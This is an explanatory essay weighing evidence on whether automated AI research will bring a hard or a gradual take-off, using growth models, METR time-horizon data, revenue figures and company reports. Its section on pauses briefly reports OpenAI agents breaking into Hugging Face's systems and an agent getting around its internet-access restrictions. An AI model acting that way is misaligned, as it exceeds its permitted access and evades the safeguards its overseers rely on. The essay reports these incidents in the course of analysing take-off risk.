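Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.4.

With these averages, each doubling of software raises the pace by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. The second doubling takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast, and a year's progress at the starting pace takes about five weeks. This is quicker than the 2.5 years in the example above, partly because software starts out improving about sixfold a year instead of threefold.

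Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2), so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with a loop that fades. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, so the results depend on where they drew each area's boundaries.

The average λ, 1.40, is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but in Jones's model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1. Computing power was growing quickly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this could make r look too large. Even if r is 1.4, a tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years with a λ of 1, instead of 17 months, because the pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio.

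Some omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after an AI model's main training, such as better tools for it to use. Economists have also tested economic models like this one mainly on research that grew by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether these models still work when labour grows a thousandfold.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop as it exists now, with people still doing much of the research, could produce a self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress would then keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.

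Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress within months. Someone could therefore think an intelligence explosion is impossible in the first sense but likely in the second.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

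- the return to research, which is how much software improves for a given increase in research effort
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third number at about 6.5, meaning that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second number therefore has to be at least 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

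They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity may have been close to zero. Anthropic's engineers have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

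That conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers. They also cite an estimate that software as a whole improves tenfold a year. With this figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

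None of this contradicts an r above 1, because Chan and colleagues' calculation begins after full automation, and a loop can be too weak while people do half the work but strong once they do none. Full automation might still not be enough if computing power for experiments counts as part of research effort, as it does in Cunningham and colleagues' model. In one version of that model, the effect of better AI depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. On the figures they cite, that share would have to be about half in the most favourable case, and in the least favourable case even 100% would not quite be enough. Almost no data exist on the current share.

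*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) states a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Suppose a small gain in AI's research ability could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of that benefit survives testing and training. If research meanwhile becomes 1% harder, the reproduction number is 1.5% ÷ 1% = 1.5. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

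A company can also speed up by hiring people and buying chips, so fast progress doesn't prove that the reproduction number is above 1. An acceleration can also sustain itself across several companies when the number is below 1 inside each of them. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from copying the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a number of 1.1. This would be close to the shared, industry-wide growth that Hanson expects.

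### Will good ideas run out?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people who expect explosive growth in machine intelligence have far too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. One of his main reasons, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), is that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep computer chips improving at the same rate increased eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

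Chalmers and Bostrom didn't properly account for discoveries becoming harder to make as a field advances. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, and his evidence was that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer while an average person didn't. That example covers only one moment very early in the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Bostrom, in an example where intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months, assumed that computers had improved at a steady rate without any increase in research effort, but for chips the effort had risen eighteenfold.

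But the growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and a loop can still accelerate if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Thorstad's chip example shows this. Chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. Cunningham and colleagues' method gives a return to research, r, of about 5 for these figures. If chips had supplied their own research labour in proportion to their capacity, progress would have accelerated despite the eighteenfold fall in research productivity. This r is too high for AI labour alone, since chip research also needed increasingly expensive equipment. Still, a steep fall in research productivity is compatible with an r well above 1.

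*CoEvoBench* (2026) provides a more direct warning. It tests language models that repeatedly try to improve AI agent systems, and the first attempt usually brings most of the gain. In runs with at least five attempts, the share of later attempts that set a new record falls by more than 50% between the first half and the second. This is consistent with models finding the easy improvements but struggling to build on them. A loop that also trained a better research model between attempts might do better.

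Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computation have brought only a steady rise in ratings.

Part of this comes from the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Gaining 400 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same history of progress is linear in ratings but exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much more AI research a better system can do, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

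Growth also can't continue forever. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model that fitted past population growth well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. But a hard take-off needs only a finite improvement. The limits would rule one out only if they were close to human level, and no one knows how far away they are.

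### Experiments and data

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week, and then gains a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments. If labour and computing power are substitutes, the new researchers can make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each one. If the two are complements, the company still runs 1,000 experiments a week, and most of the new researchers have little to do.

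Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 by studying how AI companies divide their resources between staff and chips. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, labour and computing power are substitutes, and software could accelerate on its own. In the version that accounts for the growing size of the largest training runs, they are complements, and a shortage of computing power prevents this acceleration.

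The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Kaplan and colleagues could predict the loss of large models from small ones, which suggests that many experiments can stay small. But the transformer's gains are large at high training compute and fairly small at low compute, so a researcher limited to small tests might have rejected it. Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, but they also make the largest training run more powerful by the same factor, so they don't automatically narrow the gap in scale between the two.

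Data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. But models can also learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI research offers many of these. For example, an agent can change the training code, run it and see whether the loss falls.

The survey also discusses Hector Zenil's theoretical result that a language model training on its own output can't keep improving without limit unless it receives a lasting supply of outside information or gains a symbolic way of building models. This doesn't rule out automated AI research, because every experiment brings in some outside information.

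An acceleration could also stay narrow, because some abilities are much easier to check than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that are useful in the economy. A system could become superhuman at making training more efficient, and at mathematics and programming, while remaining mediocre at running a company. That would not be a hard take-off, which requires general abilities to rise. But a narrow system might discover a method of learning from very little data, and the broader abilities could then follow quickly.

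### Work that AI can't speed up

Slow steps would limit research just as the human supervisor limits Branwen's trading program. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of a process becomes enormously faster, but the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

The limit rises as automation spreads. If people still do 5% of the work, research can be up to 20 times as fast, and if they do 1%, up to 100 times. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others in which automation leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough in both hardware and software. The model shows that the loop could continue despite bottlenecks, but whether it would is uncertain because there is hardly any evidence about which tasks will be automated last.

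AI may also be much better at improving some parts of software than others. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computation. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training as a whole is only about twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until something improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, as with code for running models, and less with new network designs.

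Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks this kind of friction will prevent a fast take-off. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance.

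Lambert also doubts that a company can make good use of thousands of agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar ideas. People decide which projects get the chips, and he doesn't expect a company to hand billions of dollars of computing power to a fully automated process.

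The shortage of tasks is mostly a problem for human supervisors, and a model good enough to replace them could plan the work itself. Control over the budget is a choice, and a company that feared losing to a rival might choose differently. The similarity of the copies is harder to overcome, and it means a low λ in the growth model. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast, and the loop would accelerate only if β were below 0.5. AI researchers that think faster would avoid some of this slowdown, because speed also helps with steps that must be done in order.

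### The length of a training run

A company has to wait for its models to train, however many researchers it has. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time needed to complete the loop once the "generation time", and thinks most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

The growth model can reach infinity because, in it, every improvement starts helping at once. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity if the generation time has any minimum above zero, no matter how large each improvement is. He thinks a minimum is very likely. He expects growth to accelerate while AI replaces slow human steps, then settle at a much faster but steady rate, and eventually level off.

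A minimum generation time doesn't rule out a hard take-off, because each generation could bring a bigger improvement than the last. If each generation takes three months, and three successive generations make software 10, 100 and 1,000 times better, software is a million times better after nine months. If research instead ran at a steady ten times today's speed, each new model would be two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead of the one before.

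Companies can also shorten the cycle by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability in less time. An agent can redesign the tools around itself in minutes, though Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

In Burtsev's model, growth depends heavily on the length of the cycle. When research is very plentiful, a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5, it can grow in a year to up to 2.25 times its size if the cycle takes six months, or up to about 130 times if it takes one month.

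### Faster progress or a hard take-off?

Whether any of these results is a hard take-off depends on how much software must improve to take AI from human level to far beyond it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, quotes Greenblatt's rough guess at what a millionfold improvement would mean. A company might go from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million that think 120 times as fast as a person. These would be clearly far beyond human level, each surpassing the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median one.

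With λ at 1, the growth model gives these times for a millionfold improvement:

| | Software starts at threefold a year | Software starts ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 790 years | 79 years |
| r = 1 | 12.6 years | 15 months |
| r = 1.5 | 2.7 years | just over 3 months |

Only the last case is a hard take-off. It needs r to be well above 1 and research to be moving very fast already when AI reaches human level. Research could reach that speed gradually, with weaker systems helping more each year, or suddenly, if millions of AIs took over the research from a few thousand people. In either case, long training runs and shortages of computing power could prevent a hard take-off.

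With an r of 0.7 and the fast start, software would still become six times as good in the first three months, a gain that would take more than a year and a half at the original pace. Progress would then slow down. The gain could disrupt whole industries, but it would be a burst of faster progress rather than a hard take-off.

In Chan and colleagues' central case, a millionfold improvement would take about 19 months from full automation, which is also too slow for a hard take-off. But the first nine doublings take 17 of those months, and the remaining eleven take about six weeks. If AI were still only around human level after 17 months because its broad abilities lagged so far behind, the rest of the rise would be a hard take-off. Six weeks is less than half of a three-month training run, though, so the last eleven doublings would have to come from much quicker training or from improvements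 that don't need a new model.

Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. They have little confidence in the exact numbers. Three years of progress in one would fall far short of a hard take-off. Ten years in one could qualify if most of the progress came within a few months and ten years of ordinary progress were enough to go from human level to far beyond it.

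## What has the record shown so far?

Gradualists and believers in hard take-off expected different things from the years before general intelligence. Christiano thought AI would earn enormous sums and visibly speed up research while people still outperformed it at many things. Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth until very late, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a method that seems irrelevant until shortly beforehand. Several years of machine-learning progress now bear on these predictions, but much of the evidence is weaker than it looks because Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected progress to look fairly steady until near the end.

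### A steady index and jumping tests

The best combined score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Growth sped up during 2024, and the best score has since risen by about 14 to 16 points a year. Chan and colleagues also describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

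Scores on some individual tests have risen very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small, unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released the games in March 2026, the best model score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to nearly 98% in September 2026, though Epoch corrected the problem set between those dates.

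Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 that same day when it ran with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. So a large rise on one test can come partly from the software around a model.

An index can stay steady while its parts jump because each test mostly registers progress within a narrow band of ability. A simple version of the relation is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)/2))

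The 2 controls how abruptly scores rise, and is only an example. If ability rises by 15 points a year, each row of this table comes four months after the one above it.

| Ability | Test of difficulty 145 | Test of difficulty 155 | Test of difficulty 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 50% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 150 | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 155 | 99% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 160 | almost 100% | 92% | 8% |
| 165 | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

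Scores on the middle test rise from 8% to 92% in eight months, although ability rises at a constant rate. With enough tests of different difficulty, one is always in the steep part of its curve.

The steady index favours the gradual view, since Christiano expected sudden gains on separate tasks to average out. But it is also fairly easy to reconcile with a hard take-off, because Yudkowsky always thought some graph would stay smooth to the end, and an algorithm that nobody has invented can't affect an index of existing models.

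The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder for gradualists to explain than the FrontierMath results, because learning unfamiliar games is close to the ability that Byrnes thinks language models lack. Scores rose quickly, but an intermediate model still scored 30% before another scored 63%.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure progress in a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes skilled people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed to get the task's length. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

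| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year, but acknowledges that the choice of tasks might explain the faster growth. Other estimates from 2026 are closer to four months.

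METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set contains too few long tasks. In March 2026 METR (2026) lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% to correct a modelling mistake. The first three rows of the table predate that correction. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes before it enlarged the set. When METR (2026) introduced the larger set in January, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and the new values mostly lay within the old margins of error.

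Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks which take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those which take half an hour, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models had already passed the easier range by early 2025, which makes the progress since then look more impressive.

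In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks needing judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

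Exponential growth in time horizons isn't enough for a hard take-off. A horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 that doubled every four months would take seven doublings, or 28 months, to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. A hard take-off would require each doubling to take less time than the last, as in Christiano's series of twelve months, six months and three. When METR checked in March 2025, a curve with a constant doubling time fitted much better than one with a shrinking doubling time. The trend has since become steeper, but one change of pace is only weak evidence for a feedback loop, which should shorten the doubling time repeatedly.

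The long record of weaker systems supports the view that take-off will be gradual, at least for language models. It doesn't rule out a later hard take-off, because a company's models would have to pass through these same levels of capability before they could take over AI research.

### The same models at work

Tasks at work are messier than METR's, which are self-contained and can be scored by computer. The people METR times are new to each project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it.

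In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the test results with what companies have published about their own use of AI. He calculates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes for real research work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

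OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration*, sounds more optimistic. It estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently.

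These two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents had become much more likely to finish a long task, but not much more reliable on short ones. This is a rough calculation from two points on each curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but it shows how someone could find either rapid progress or very little in the same company, depending on the success rate they chose.

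Naam's comparison is good evidence against assuming that an AI with a 16-hour time horizon can do two days of a researcher's job. It favours a slower take-off, though less than one might expect from a factor of 33. If real work lagged behind the tests by a constant factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. If that continues, a smooth rise on tests could translate into a much slower rise in what AI can do unaided.

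### Revenue as a test

In a 2023 forum comment, Christiano proposed using AI revenue to compare the two views. He thought a slow take-off implied that general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. A hard take-off implied less, but nobody had said how much, so he spread that view's prediction evenly across the six powers of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion.

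Revenue was probably about to reach $1 billion, which would take it through two of the six powers of ten. It had only a two-thirds chance of getting that far if the hard take-off view was right, but was almost certain to if the gradual view was right. Reaching $1 billion would therefore favour the gradual view by 3 to 2, and reaching $100 billion by 3 to 1.

AI companies appear to have passed that mark. In August 2026 Reuters reported, from a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both figures are unaudited and scale up revenue from a short period to a whole year. Their sum, $135 billion, favours the gradual view by a little over 3 to 1 on Christiano's method. Someone who began with even odds would now give a hard take-off about a 24% chance.

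Byrnes objected that he had never made the prediction Christiano attributed to him. He didn't regard language models as an early form of general intelligence, so his belief in a hard take-off implied nothing about how much they would earn. He argued that the internet had enormous economic effects without leading to general intelligence, and that language models could do the same before levelling off. He also thought $1 billion had always been an easy target, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year.

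Christiano answered that any claim about take-off speed implies that weaker AI won't transform the world first. He asked why such systems should be able to earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. His question is reasonable, but Byrnes is right that the result depends on the assumed range. If the prediction is spread between $1 billion and $10 trillion instead, revenue of $135 billion favours the gradual view by only about 2 to 1.

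Revenue growth has also sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold early in 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, as it had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. If one company earns $20 billion and triples each year, and another earns $10 billion and grows tenfold, their combined growth rises from 5.3-fold in the first year to 7.4-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has accelerated.

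If revenue grew eightfold a year, it would rise from $135 billion to $10 trillion in just over two years. At 4.7-fold, that would take nearly three. If AI took over its own research at the end of 2027, revenue would be less than $2 trillion by then, even at the faster rate. Christiano could then have been right that AI would have large early effects, even though there had been far too little time for a four-year doubling of the economy. Today's revenue is around a tenth of one percent of world output, so his economic test for take-off speed hasn't really begun.

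### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence about a feedback loop comes from inside the companies. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

Having AI write 80% of the code speeds up research by less than a factor of five, and Anthropic didn't claim otherwise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly called the speed-up significant but less than twofold. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

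METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Their results, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, depend partly on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been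 surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

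Employees reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. The polls could still be consistent with a twofold speed-up, because if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes about twice as fast.

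More usefully, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. People can misjudge such trades in a survey, but this result is much closer to METR's twofold estimate than to the 12-fold one.

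### Is the acceleration real?

Epoch's index of public models shows no comparable acceleration across the industry. The difference is partly because METR included unreleased models and partly, in Naam's view, because Anthropic was catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI.

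The trend could also be partly a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and found that it fits a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, AI may still be speeding up research, but by less than METR's headline figure suggests. METR also warned that its index uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

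Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence from the public version, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details might help competitors go faster. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but the redactions mean that readers must trust METR's judgement on the best evidence of self-acceleration so far.

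A twofold speed-up with people still in charge doesn't very strongly favour either gradualism or a hard take-off caused by automated research. Gradualists expected it before full automation, but one would also expect it on the way to such a take-off. It does count against the idea that AI research would stay unaffected until a system could do all of it.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) says he thinks the findings strongly support an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately support an acceleration that continues to superintelligence. More research labour has already helped, so a shortage of computing power for experiments can't have been a severe limit from the start, though it could still become one later. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role in the faster progress has to explain it some other way, most likely by supposing that progress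 has become easier, which would also strengthen the feedback loop.

A twofold speedup is still far from a hard take-off. Compressing ten years of progress into three months would require research to go 40 times as fast as before. METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about several bottlenecks during the investigation and wasn't confident.

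### The Olympiad bet and newer forecasts

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed on that could be tested fairly soon, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. Two general models reached it in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won.

The result favours Yudkowsky's forecasting by about 2 to 1. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky somewhat more on questions like this one, but both had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem below 4%, and neither of the two models solved the sixth problem in 2025.

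The bet provides even less evidence about take-off. Progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but a system had come within one point of gold a year earlier, which is the kind of precursor he predicts. Underestimating the speed of progress is consistent with believing that it is gradual.

Forecasters have since underestimated AI research too. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how METR's findings changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date from about 2030 to 2027 for an AI that can do all AI research better than people. The group's members also gave chances ranging from 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Since they expect the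 superhuman researcher sometime in 2027, they think the two could well arrive less than a year apart.

Christiano now expects very rapid progress as well. He has joined OpenAI's board and, speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government. He had always expected progress to accelerate once AI became good enough at improving AI, and he now thinks that point is much closer, so he hasn't necessarily adopted Yudkowsky's view.

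These revisions are weaker evidence than they might seem, because many of them respond to the same redacted findings. Cotra, who now works at METR and is also alarmed, agreed with sceptics that the debate needs much more concrete evidence. Mother Jones notes that even most people who worry about such risks expect the extreme ones to be years away rather than months.

### Pauses

AI companies also chose to slow some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused most training and use of its most capable models with tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release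 of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also stopped some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was still progressing at about twice its earlier pace.

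The pauses make any extrapolation less certain, because a growth model can't predict when a company will stop. They are also evidence against the assumption that competition always forces developers to continue. But a two-week pause makes little difference to a take-off that lasts years, and in a take-off that lasts two months it helps only if somebody recognises what is happening early enough to call for one.

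Holding back releases can also make gradual progress inside a company look like a jump from outside. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its staff were already using its best internal model for research. If companies keep their strongest systems private while they keep improving them, the weaker versions that Christiano expects will still exist, but the rest of the world won't see them or earn anything from them.
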